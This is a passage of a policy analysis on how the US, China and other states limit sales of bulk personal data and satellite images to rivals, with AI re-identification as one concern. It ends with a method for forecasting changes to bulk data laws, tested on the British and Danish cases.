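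*Closing the Front Door* (Licata, 2026) recounts the Duke study and a more serious development from the war with Iran. In April 2026, US Central Command confirmed that it had received several reports of adversaries using commercial location data to target or watch American personnel in the Persian Gulf. This does not show that any particular strike relied on such data. Finding a base from location data also does not require AI. In 2018, a public map of joggers' routes from the fitness app Strava revealed the layout of military sites in Afghanistan and Syria. AI matters more for identifying the people at a base.

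### What Executive Order 14117 says about AI

On 28 February 2024, President Joe Biden ordered the Justice Department to restrict sales of Americans' sensitive data to hostile states. *Executive Order 14117* (Biden, 2024) gives two reasons that involve AI: rivals could find people with hidden links to the government by "recognizing patterns across multiple unrelated datasets", and they could use bulk data to "fuel the creation and refinement of AI". Any agency has the same two reasons to collect data, since it can use the data to look people up and train models. Biden also warned that better technology and large datasets increasingly let rivals re-identify people from health records that don't include names.

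Here a president openly gave AI as a reason to stop other countries from buying commercial data, although American agencies have not given it as a reason for their own purchases. Officials can describe a rival's methods more freely than their own, so such a statement is useful evidence of what a government thinks AI can do with a dataset, though it does not prove that the government does the same.

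AI was not the original reason for the policy. Biden's order expanded a national emergency that Donald Trump had declared in May 2019. American officials had worried about Chinese data collection since at least 2015, when they discovered that hackers had stolen background-check records on 21.5 million people from the government's personnel office.

### The Justice Department's rule

*Access to U.S. Sensitive Personal Data and Government-Related Data* (2025), the Justice Department's rule in the Code of Federal Regulations, took effect on 8 April 2025. It covers six countries: China (including Hong Kong and Macau), Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela. It also applies to "covered persons", mainly companies that are based in those countries or have at least half their ownership there, those companies' employees outside the United States, and people who live mainly in one of the six.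 A Chinese citizen living in the United States normally counts as an American under the rule.

American companies may not sell or license bulk sensitive data to these buyers, or give them access to bulk genetic data under any kind of deal. They may agree to supplier contracts, employment contracts and investments that would give a covered person access to other bulk sensitive data, but only if they follow government security requirements. These agreements are called "restricted".

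A dataset counts as bulk once it passes a threshold that depends on the type of data.

| Type of data | Bulk if it covers more than |
|---|---|
| Human genomes | 100 people |
| Related biological data, such as large-scale protein measurements | 1,000 people |
| Biometric identifiers, such as face scans and voice prints | 1,000 people |
| Locations precise to within 1,000 metres | 1,000 devices |
| Health data | 10,000 people |
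| Financial data | 10,000 people |
| Linked identifiers, such as a name with a Social Security number | 100,000 people |

If a dataset combines several types, the lowest threshold applies. Data still counts toward the threshold if it is encrypted or the names are removed, which fits Biden's concern about re-identification. There is no minimum for precise locations within listed sensitive government areas, or for personal data that the seller markets as being about current or recent government staff, including soldiers.

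The Justice Department's *Data Security* web page describes these rules as "effectively export controls". They do not require companies to keep data in the United States, and Biden's order expressly ruled out a general requirement of that kind.

### A company with location data on 1,500 phones

Suppose an American weather app has precise location histories for 1,500 users' phones. Holding them does not break the rule, because the threshold applies to data that a foreign party can get.

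| What the company does | Result under the rule |
|---|---|
| Sells all the histories to a company based in China | Banned |
| Sells them to a French company with no ties to the six countries | Allowed if the contract bars resale to those countries or covered persons |
| Pays a Chinese cloud company to store them | Restricted, so it must meet the security requirements |
| Hires an engineer living in Russia who can see them | Restricted in the same way |
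| Sells them to another American company | Not covered |
| Sells histories for 900 phones to the Chinese company in March | Below the threshold, unless they include a listed site or the seller markets them as government staff |
| Sells the same buyer the other 600 in September | Banned, because the two sales total 1,500 phones within 12 months |

If the app rounded every location to the nearest few kilometres, the data would no longer count as precise. The rounding would hide the building where someone works, but probably not the town where they live.

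The 12-month total counts only sales between the same two parties. A Chinese company could buy histories for 900 phones from each of 20 unconnected apps and end up with 18,000, without any one seller passing the threshold. A separate 2024 law, the Protecting Americans' Data from Foreign Adversaries Act, closes part of this gap because it has no minimum number of people. But it applies only to brokers selling data they did not collect themselves, so an app selling its own users' locations can fall outside it.

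The rule also deals awkwardly with matching across datasets, the danger that Biden described. It does not cover a list of phones' hardware addresses if the buyer would need data from an unrelated seller to connect those addresses to people. An intelligence service with a good model and several suppliers could make that connection. The rule also exempts data that anyone can freely get online, so it does not stop a rival from re-identifying people from their public posts.

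It covers trained models more thoroughly. In one official example, a chatbot trained on Americans' health data can repeat those data when prompted. Its American maker cannot license it to a Chinese parent company, because the parent could use it to extract the records. This restriction would probably not cover a model that has learned what a soldier's movements look like but cannot reproduce anyone's history. Neither Britain's code on bulk datasets nor the American framework for agencies' purchases has a comparable provision.

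### Little enforcement so far

The Justice Department published guidance on the rule in April 2025, but the programme has "largely remained inert" since then, according to Licata, who helped run it and wants Congress to fund it. The department had brought no civil cases by August 2026, and no case appears to have become public since. The administration's 2027 budget request included no money for the programme, which the department had estimated would cost about $15 million a year. Congress has authorised ten times that amount for a similar programme on American investment abroad.

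Licata blames heavy staff losses, the complexity of the rule and the government's wider reluctance to mention China when it restricts Chinese technology. The legal power already exists, so the actual limits are money and politics.

The FTC, the US consumer protection agency, enforces the 2024 law on data brokers and has done slightly more. It wrote to 13 brokers, warning of penalties of up to $53,088 per violation and noting that some had offered data on whether people were in the armed forces. Bloomberg Law's *FTC Cautions Data Brokers Against Sharing With China, Russia* (2026) dates the letters to 9 February. If each person's record counted as a separate violation, a broker that sold data on 1,500 people could face nearly $80 million in penalties.

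Private lawyers are also trying to use the Justice Department's rule. Law360's *Google Data Sharing With Temu Violates DOJ Rule, Suit Says* describes a proposed class action in California that accuses Google of sharing internet users' data with Temu, a Chinese shopping company.

Data sales to the countries concerned may be continuing. For 2025, 33 brokers told California that they had sold or shared data with "foreign actors", which state law defines as governments or companies tied to China, Russia, Iran or North Korea. Some of these deals may have been legal, because they came before April or involved too few people. Companies still have to comply. WilmerHale's *Data Center Security* (2026), a law firm's late-October advice to clients, lists the programme among the federal requirements that data-centre developers should plan for.

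### TikTok

The same concern applied on a much larger scale to TikTok, a video app with about 170 million American users and a Chinese parent company, ByteDance. Trump tried to ban it by executive order in 2020, but courts blocked him. In April 2024, large majorities of both parties in Congress passed a law requiring ByteDance to sell the app by 19 January 2025 or lose access to American app stores and hosting services.

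The government gave two reasons for the law: China could obtain users' data, and it could secretly manipulate what they watched. A federal appeals court accepted both in December 2024. The Supreme Court upheld the law unanimously the next month but relied only on the first. It reasoned that TikTok collected a vast amount of sensitive information, that Chinese law could require ByteDance to help China's intelligence services, and that China had spent years building datasets on Americans. TikTok objected that China had better ways to spy and that nobody had shown it using the app to do so, but the justices deferred to the government's prediction of what China might do.

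Their reasoning did not depend on AI, but better AI analysis would make the same argument easier to apply to other foreign apps. A model could infer someone's health worries or politics from their video viewing history, which a person would find hard to interpret.

Trump returned to office the day after the deadline and repeatedly postponed enforcement while negotiating with China. In January 2026 a new joint venture took over the American app's data and content moderation. The technology company Oracle, the investment firm Silver Lake and the Emirati fund MGX each hold 15%. ByteDance kept 19.9%, just under the 20% at which the law would still treat the app as foreign-controlled. Oracle stores the American users' data, and the venture retrains a recommendation algorithm licensed from ByteDance.

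TikTok had offered to store its data with Oracle years earlier, but the government rejected that plan as inadequate, so the main change is who controls the company. The sale did not reduce what the app gathers, and the new venture's privacy policy allowed it to collect precise locations with users' permission. Critics also doubt that the deal complies with the 2024 law, which bars cooperation with ByteDance on the algorithm.

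### China's limits on data and AI

China restricts outgoing data more broadly than the United States does. Under laws from 2017 and 2021, companies need a government security assessment before they send abroad personal data on large numbers of people or "important data", a loosely defined category. China has also had special rules for genetic data since 1998. The current rules bar foreign organisations from collecting Chinese genetic material in China themselves and require them to work with a Chinese partner. Sharing genome sequences from more than 500 people with a foreign organisation requires a security review. The 1998 date suggests that the genetic rules began with concern over foreign scientists taking samples, long before modern AI.

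The clearest case of the mirror effect involves records that were already public. *Harnessed Lightning* (2021), a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, identified 343 contracts for AI equipment among more than 66,000 Chinese military procurement records. In 2023 foreign subscribers lost access to some Chinese company records and to parts of CNKI, China's main academic database. *The Wall Street Journal* reported in May 2023 that American think tanks' use of such open sources had prompted the restrictions. Chinese officials had seen what foreigners could learn by combining thousands of individually harmless documents, and language models have since made that work much easier. The restrictions also hurt China, because foreign investors use the same company records to check their business partners.

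Chinese policy has moved towards secrecy in some areas, but in March 2024, after complaints from businesses, regulators relaxed the rules on exporting ordinary personal data. A company now generally needs a security assessment if it exports such data on more than a million people in a year. The previous threshold was 100,000 people over as much as two years. Regulators made this change while AI was improving quickly, so economic interests evidently outweighed any new concern about what foreigners could learn from the data using AI.

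A more recent proposal would restrict the tools of analysis instead of the data. On 16 October 2026, China published draft export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that companies would need permission to deploy restricted models overseas, but not to offer access through websites, apps or programming interfaces. Technology already public through open-source releases or papers would be exempt. The commerce ministry said that most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that one aim was to prevent misuse.

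The draft would do little to stop a foreign agency from analysing data about Chinese citizens, because the agency could download a Chinese model that is already public or use an American one. An agency that used a Chinese model online would also send its data to a Chinese company. Competition over AI technology therefore explains the draft better than protection of Chinese data.

### Satellite images

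Governments faced a similar problem when private companies began selling detailed satellite images. In 1996 Congress barred American companies from selling images of Israel sharper than those available from foreign competitors. Regulators set the limit at about two metres per pixel, too coarse to show most cars clearly.

The limit lasted until 2020. By then foreign companies were selling much sharper images, and Oxford archaeologists who needed them for research had pointed this out to the regulator. The regulator changed the limit to 0.4 metres, so 25 pixels now cover the area that one did before. The law remains, but it ties the limit to what foreign companies sell, so better foreign satellites removed most of its effect. Limits on personal data have the same weakness if a rival can buy similar records from a third country, which is why the Justice Department's rule requires contracts with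 other foreign buyers to ban resale.

Governments can also limit others' access to images during a war. In late 2001 the Pentagon bought exclusive rights to the company Space Imaging's images of Afghanistan, for about $1.9 million a month, rather than ordering it to stop photographing the country. Buying exclusive access would be much harder today because there are many more satellites and sellers.

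During the 2026 war with Iran, the American company Planet first delayed new images of parts of the Middle East by four days, then by two weeks. Reuters reported in April that Planet had begun withholding images of the conflict area indefinitely at the US government's request. The stated reason was that adversaries could use the images to attack American and allied forces, but journalists and aid groups also lost a way to check what the strikes had hit. The request did not bind sellers outside American control, and press reports described a Chinese company, MizarVision, posting images of American forces in the region with aircraft and equipment labelled by AI. Automatic labelling makes such images useful to a military with few trained analysts, which strengthens the case for wartime limits. But those limits are less effective when foreign suppliers can provide the images.

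### Is the real motive protectionism?

Critics often suspect that governments use security to justify helping domestic companies. That suspicion is least plausible for the Justice Department's rule, which mostly costs American companies money by taking away customers and adding paperwork. The rule also leaves Chinese shopping apps free to collect data directly from Americans, and a rule meant to protect American retailers would be unlikely to allow that.

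TikTok is a stronger case for the critics. A ban would have helped its American competitors, the eventual deal gave American investors a share of a valuable business, and Trump made the app part of trade talks with China. He also postponed the ban repeatedly over a year, which is hard to explain if the data were an urgent danger. But Congress passed the law with wide support before anyone knew who the buyers would be, so commercial gain does not explain why it passed.

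The next American limits may be harder to separate from industrial policy. *America Must Protect Its Training Data* (Dagher, 2026) argues that the government should use existing law to stop American companies from selling specialised training data to Chinese AI laboratories. Companies such as Scale AI and Mercor make this data for AI developers. Much of it need not be about identifiable people, so the limits would be meant to preserve the American lead in AI, like the controls on advanced chips, rather than to protect citizens from surveillance.

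Other governments now apply America's reasoning to American companies. A 2018 US law, the CLOUD Act, lets American authorities demand data that American providers store abroad. France's SecNumCloud certification therefore requires cloud companies to be protected from non-European laws. International Business Times' *The U.S.'s Reach Into Foreign Data is Facing Pushback* (2026) reports that Secretary of State Marco Rubio has told diplomats to challenge foreign rules that could make American technology companies lose contracts. European governments have an interest in keeping their records out of reach of American warrants even though, as American officials can argue, American courts are independent and China's are not.

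### Barring foreign buyers while buying at home

The Justice Department's rule exempts the US government's own business, and American agencies still buy commercial data about Americans. Biden's order warned that hostile states could use such data to profile activists, journalists and political figures. Critics of these purchases can point out that the same records would let an American official profile the same people.

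Defenders reply that a foreign intelligence service does not answer to American courts or voters, while domestic agencies must follow the Constitution and face oversight. This justifies treating the two differently, but the argument is less convincing when domestic agencies buy data without a judge's review.

A practical objection is that agencies' purchases help pay for databases that rivals can steal. In January 2025 hackers breached Gravy Analytics, a location-data broker whose subsidiary Venntel had sold data to US agencies. The Justice Department's rule could not have prevented the breach because no sale took place. Limits on what apps may collect would protect the data from both thieves and foreign buyers, but would also leave American agencies with less to buy.

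## Choosing and weighing early signals

Most of the policy changes described so far had more than one plausible cause, and several proposals never became law. An analyst watching a new case needs signals that distinguish a real shift from ordinary politics, and a way to combine them without counting the same evidence twice.

### What makes a signal useful

A useful signal appears early and in public, and is much more likely to appear if the shift is coming than if it is not. Analysts often neglect this last property, which Heuer (1999) called diagnosticity in *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, a collection of articles first written for CIA analysts. He compared weak evidence to a fever, which shows that a patient is ill but hardly helps a doctor name the illness. A bigger security service budget is similarly weak evidence, because governments raise such budgets for many reasons.

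Heuer advised analysts to compare each piece of evidence with every plausible explanation, and to try to disprove explanations rather than confirm a favourite. For bulk data there are at least three: nothing will change, AI will help to change a rule, or the rule will change for reasons unrelated to AI. Many signals distinguish change from no change, but far fewer separate a change that AI helped to cause from one that a war or an attack would have produced anyway.

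How early a signal must come depends on what the analyst's readers can do with it. The top mark on a scale in a Casualty Actuarial Society presentation (2019) goes to information that arrives more than six months before an event, which leaves time for a planned response. One to three months' notice allows only a quick reaction.

These methods do not guarantee good forecasts. RAND, an American research organisation, found that US intelligence agencies had promoted structured methods like these but made little effort to check whether they improved analysis.

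The first step is to write down a claim that could turn out to be false. The rest of this section uses the claim that, within two years, the state will put into force a looser rule on bulk data, with AI as one of the documented reasons.

### Ten signals of a shift

The last column of the table gives each signal's likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely the signal is if the claim is true than if it is false. These ratios are illustrative, not measured. The lead times are rough estimates, many based on only one or two cases.

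| Signal | Where to look | Typical lead time | Innocent explanation | Illustrative ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Officials complain that safeguards block model training | Reviews of surveillance laws, evidence to parliament | 1–3 years | The agency wants less paperwork of every kind | 4 |
| Purchases of computing power and data-merging software | Procurement notices, budgets | 1–3 years | Old systems need replacing | 1.2 |
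| New definitions of "collection", "public" or "sensitive" | Draft bills, codes of practice, agency guidelines | 6–18 months | Lawyers are updating old terms | 3 |
| Exemptions for research and testing | Draft bills, AI policies | Up to a year | Engineers need realistic test data | 3 |
| Longer retention | Bills, consultation papers | 3–12 months | Some investigations take decades | 1.5 |
| "Any lawful use" clauses | Contracts, suppliers' usage policies | Up to 6 months | The buyer wants the same terms from every supplier | 2 |
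| Renewal attached to a must-pass bill | Legislative calendars | Weeks | The session is nearly over | 1.2 |
| New request types in transparency reports | Companies' half-yearly reports | None, as reports appear months after the requests | The company has changed how it counts | 2 |
| New lists of data barred to foreigners | Official gazettes, export-control notices | About a year, if any | Fear of espionage, or trade rivalry | 1.5 |
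| Weaker oversight bodies | Budgets, vacancies, annual reports | Months to years | General spending cuts | 1.5 |

Complaints about model training get the highest ratio because officials have little reason to mention training unless they want data for it. Such complaints are less likely where agencies can get data without a new law, as American agencies do when they buy it commercially.

Changes in definitions get little attention because they look technical. In 2016 Denmark's government eased the rules requiring PET, its domestic intelligence service, to delete personal data. PET's computers apparently could not remove part of a document without slow manual work. The oversight board objected that "document" increasingly meant a whole database, so PET would seldom have to delete anything. According to EDRi's *Denmark weakening the oversight of intelligence services*, parliament passed the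 change by an overwhelming majority, and the Danish press hardly covered the debate. Old computers may well have been the real reason for the change, but the new rule still let PET keep more data.

Matthew Guariglia of the digital rights group EFF told Nazzaro, in *Anthropic clash with Pentagon fuels government surveillance fears*, that people should watch "the laying of infrastructure" because "use cases tend to come later". That is good advice for working out what an agency could do, but a poor guide to what it will ask for, because agencies buy computers whether or not they want new powers. In July 2025, for instance, Britain gave its national security investment fund another £330 million over four years, and Privacy International could say only that the technologies the fund backs "may include AI". An order for software that joins two named databases would deserve a much higher ratio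 than 1.2.

Three of the signals come too late to give much warning. By the time a renewal is in a must-pass bill, its supporters have usually been asking for it for months. "Any lawful use" clauses and new request types can show that practice has already changed under the existing law. An analyst who cares about agency practice as well as legislation should still follow them.

### Signals that count against a shift

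Deletions, closed programmes and new warrant rules lower the probability of a shift, so their likelihood ratios are below one. Each needs a check, because models trained on a dataset can remain after the dataset is deleted, parts of a closed programme can survive, and a warrant rule that applies only to the use of search terms may not cover AI searches.

Stronger oversight may be a weak signal, with a likelihood ratio close to one, because governments can offer new safeguards to win support for wider powers. In 2024 a broad majority in the Danish parliament agreed to strengthen the board that supervises the intelligence services, acting on part of a 2022 evaluation of the law on PET. The next year the government introduced a bill on the remaining parts, including PET's wish to work with larger amounts of data. Britain also introduced its double lock in the same act that confirmed the bulk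 powers.

### Turning signals into a probability

The analyst's starting probability, or prior, should come from a count of past changes. Britain's Parliament, for example, has substantially loosened Part 7 of the Investigatory Powers Act once in the ten years since passing it. That suggests a probability of about 10% a year, or 19% over two years. A rate based on one event is weakly supported, but it is better than a number chosen because the latest news is alarming.

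Signals are easiest to combine as odds. A probability of 20% is odds of 1 to 4, and each signal multiplies the odds by its likelihood ratio:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

Suppose that officials complain about model training, and that a separate source later reveals a new definition of "public" data.

| Step | Ratio | Odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior | – | 1 to 4 | 20% |
| Complaint about model training | 4 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
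| New definition, from an independent source | 3 | 3 to 1 | 75% |
| New definition, from the same document as the complaint | 1.2 instead of 3 | 1.2 to 1 | 55% |

The last row replaces the one above it if both signals come from one document. The analyst must then estimate how much more likely the new definition is in cases that lead to a new rule than in cases that do not, given that officials have already published the complaint. A ministry that complains about a rule often suggests new wording in the same paper, whether or not the change happens. If it does so in 60% of the cases that lead to a new rule and 50% of those that do not, the ratio is only 1.2. Treating the two signals as independent would overstate the probability of a new rule by about 20 percentage points.

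News coverage causes the same error on a larger scale. Thirty articles about one government report are still one piece of evidence, so an analyst should trace each signal back to the document or decision that produced it.

The absence of a signal is also evidence, but it is very weak evidence where agencies rarely speak in public. Suppose officials complain publicly in 40% of cases where a shift is coming and 10% of cases where it is not. Silence then lowers a 20% prior probability of a shift to about 14%. In a more secretive state, the figures might be 10% and 2.5%. A complaint would still be four times as likely when a shift is coming, but silence would lower the same prior only to about 19%.

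The final number is less precise than it looks. A prior of 10% to 30%, combined with two signals whose joint likelihood ratio is between 3 and 12, gives a result anywhere from 25% to 84%. Analysts who disagree can still use the arithmetic to find out whether they differ about the prior, the strength of a signal, or whether two signals are independent.

### Britain, where the rule changed

The next table tests the signals against two real cases. In Britain, the new regime for less private datasets came into force 20 months after the Home Office's complaint of February 2023. In Denmark, a similar proposal stalled. The table shows what an analyst could have seen in Britain by the end of June 2023, when Anderson published his review, and in Denmark on 25 April 2025, when the government introduced its bill. It covers the five signals that can be checked in official papers.

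| Signal | Britain, June 2023 | Denmark, April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Complaint about model training | Yes | Partly: the 2022 evaluation cited a need for more data |
| New definition | Yes: "low or no" expectation of privacy | Yes: storing people's data is not the same as investigating them |
| Exemption for research and testing | Not yet: it appeared later, in the code of practice | Yes |
| Longer retention | Under review: longer warrants | Yes: 25 years instead of 15 in spying cases |
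| Weaker oversight | Not yet: the cuts came in October 2024 | No: parliament had strengthened it |
| Result | New rule in force, October 2024 | Bill postponed, May 2025 |

With the illustrative numbers, the Home Office's complaint would have raised a 20% prior to 50%. The proposed new definition was hardly independent of that complaint, because Anderson was reviewing the Home Office's own proposals. An analyst who noticed this would have raised the estimate only to about 55%, instead of the 75% that would come from counting the definition as a separate signal.

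The higher figure would have been closer to the truth, but the double counting was still unsound. Anderson's support for the main proposal was a better reason to go above 55%. He had no duty to agree with the government, so his support was new evidence that Parliament would accept the proposal.

This test is also easier than a real forecast because several of the signals in the table came from the British case and so naturally fit it.

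### Denmark, where it stalled

Denmark showed more of the signals than Britain, and more clearly. The Danish bill, Justitsministeriet's *Forslag til Lov om ændring af lov om Politiets Efterretningstjeneste (PET)* (2025), was meant to support "data- and analysis-based" intelligence work. It would have let PET copy large datasets into a separate store, which could include public information, records from other Danish authorities and data mainly about foreigners.

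*Teknisk gennemgang af forslag til lov* (2025), a briefing by officials for the Danish parliament, explains that PET could look for general patterns in the store, but a search for a particular person would have to follow the ordinary rules. The government reasoned that being in the store affected people about as much as appearing on social media or in another authority's register. PET could also gather data to develop computer systems, such as pictures for teaching software to recognise weapons. MI5 had given Anderson almost the same example two years earlier, so a British argument may be a useful early signal for other countries.

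Parts of the bill were unrelated to AI. The government wanted longer retention in spying cases because foreign intelligence officers may return to Denmark after many years. One purpose of copying the data was to let PET search it without leaving traces that a foreign service could notice.

On 8 May 2025, 13 days after introducing the bill, the justice minister, Peter Hummelgaard, asked parliament to postpone it. In a statement published by Folketinget, he cited worries about too little time for debate. He also cited criticism of the bill, which he attributed partly to misunderstanding and partly to political disagreement. The day before, the chair of Denmark's Data Ethics Council had written to him to criticise the process. Two months later, in a reply published by Folketinget (2025), Hummelgaard still denied that PET could gather everything about every Dane. He said it would obtain whole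 public registers only in exceptional cases, and health data only for especially weighty reasons.

An analyst who used the table would therefore have correctly identified that the government wanted the change but wrongly expected it to happen soon. All three signals in the bill came from the same document, so adding them up would have made the analyst very confident just before the plan stalled. Ikani (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, argues that warnings succeed or fail by degrees, and that analysts should judge a warning's accuracy separately from how well it reached decision-makers and whether they acted on it. The Danish forecast should likewise be scored separately on the government's intention and on the outcome.

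A simple remedy is to forecast in two steps:

chance of a new rule = chance of a proposal × chance that it passes

If the first step has a 75% chance and the second 60%, the chance of both is 45%. The signals in the table mostly bear on the first step. For the second, the analyst needs to count votes, check whose data the proposal covers and see who objects. Britain's category was for data with little expectation of privacy, while the Danish bill could cover ordinary voters' public records. Denmark's medical association also wrote to the minister to object, and objections from a profession that seldom comments on intelligence law are a bad sign for a bill.

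The same remedy would have helped with the proposal for compulsory message scanning in the European Union. Denmark clearly wanted it. According to The Record's *Denmark reportedly withdraws Chat Control proposal following controversy*, the plan failed because Germany announced on 8 October 2025 that it would not support it.

### How the judgement goes wrong

British intelligence had used bulk personal datasets for more than a century before a parliamentary committee first revealed the practice in March 2015, so nobody relying on public signals could have seen it grow. Ikani describes the opposite problem, in which the right signals are public but hard to find among large amounts of irrelevant information. Agency heads add to that information when they boast about AI in general terms without saying what they use it for.

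Another mistake is to treat rhetoric as a statement of intent. The Pentagon's refusal of Anthropic's terms, for example, did not show that it planned mass surveillance. Emil Michael, its chief technology officer, called that idea "crazy", and Owen Daniels of Georgetown University told Nazzaro that such a plan "seems unlikely", given the restrictions in American law. Michael's denial is also weak evidence, because the Pentagon would probably have made it whether or not it had such a plan. Critics' optimism deserves the same caution. Senator Ron Wyden told Sledge in November 2026 that he had never felt so close to real reform of Section 702, but campaigners have an incentive to sound optimistic before a vote.

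Past behaviour can also mislead. Congress had spent months postponing the expiry of Section 702, as Guariglia complained in *The 702 Ultimatum* (2026) two days before the law lapsed. Anyone who expected another postponement would have been wrong. Repeated short extensions may suggest a habit of renewal, but they also show that nobody has the votes for a lasting settlement.

The effect of a trigger event is easy to mistake for an effect of AI, and the reverse mistake is also possible. In September 2026 the Danish government proposed a large increase in funding for PET and the police. Justitsministeriet's *Regeringen vil sikre kæmpe saltvandsindsprøjtning i PET og politiet* (2026) attributed the increase to the threat from Russia. In November, after an alleged Russian assassination attempt, the new justice minister, Nicolai Wammen, promised PET "better tools", according to B.T.'s *Regering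 vi skærpe straffe efter attentatforsøg og styrke PET* (2026). If a new bill again covers the large datasets, the alleged attempt will explain the timing, but the wish for them goes back to at least 2022.

An analyst can separate the two causes by checking whether each power would help with the event that prompted it. Longer retention in spying cases would plausibly help against Russian agents. Permission to train software on pictures of weapons would have much less to do with an assassination plot, so including it in the bill would suggest that it came from the older plan.

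The United States and Britain attract attention because they publish so much, so a raw count of signals measures openness as well as intent. Ikani notes that the traditional research on surprise attacks is also mostly about the United States. If one country publishes eight of the kinds of document in the table and shows signals in four, and another publishes two and shows a signal in one, each shows signals in half the kinds it publishes. For China, police contracts are a better source than parliamentary papers. Denmark's papers are public and detailed, but an analyst who reads only English would miss most of them.

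### Recording forecasts so that they can be scored

A useful forecast names an event, a deadline and the source that will be used to check whether it happened. "Pressure for bulk data will grow" names none of these, so it can't be proved wrong. The analyst should also write down the probability, the date and the ratio given to each signal before the result is known, because people easily misremember how confident they were.

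| Question | Deadline | What will settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Will Denmark's parliament pass L72, a bill on bulk interception by the foreign intelligence service? | 31 December 2026 | The final vote |
| Will Congress restore Section 702? | 17 March 2027 | A signed law |
| If it does, will the FBI need a warrant to search for Americans? | 17 March 2027 | The text of that law |
| Will Denmark's government introduce a new bill on large datasets for PET? | 31 December 2027 | The parliament's list of bills |
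| Will Britain's government introduce a bill to replace the Investigatory Powers Act? | 31 December 2030 | The bill's text |

The first question will be answered very soon, as *Danish Spy Bill Tests Source Protection* (Teige, 2026) reports that parliament has scheduled its final consideration of L72 for 18 December. The last question tests Anderson's view that technology, including AI, will probably require a completely new act for the 2030s. Each "yes" also needs a note on whether officials gave AI as a reason, because a new law alone would not confirm the claim about AI's role.

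The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the result, where the result is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better.

| Forecast | Score if it happens | Score if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.64 | 0.04 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 75% | 0.06 | 0.56 |

An analyst should compare the average score with that of a simple rule. If such changes happen 20% of the time, someone who ignores every signal and always answers 20% will average 0.16. Signals are worth following only if they lead to a lower score. Even political experts can fail this kind of test. In a long-running study by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, they did worse than simple statistical rules that extrapolated from the past.

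An analyst also needs many forecasts to learn anything. Even a perfectly calibrated analyst who gives ten independent events a 70% chance each will see from five to nine of them happen about 92% of the time. Few states change a rule on bulk data in a given year, so an analyst should cover several countries and add smaller questions about consultations, drafts and committee votes. After a few dozen answers, the analyst will be able to see from the record which of the illustrative ratios were too high.
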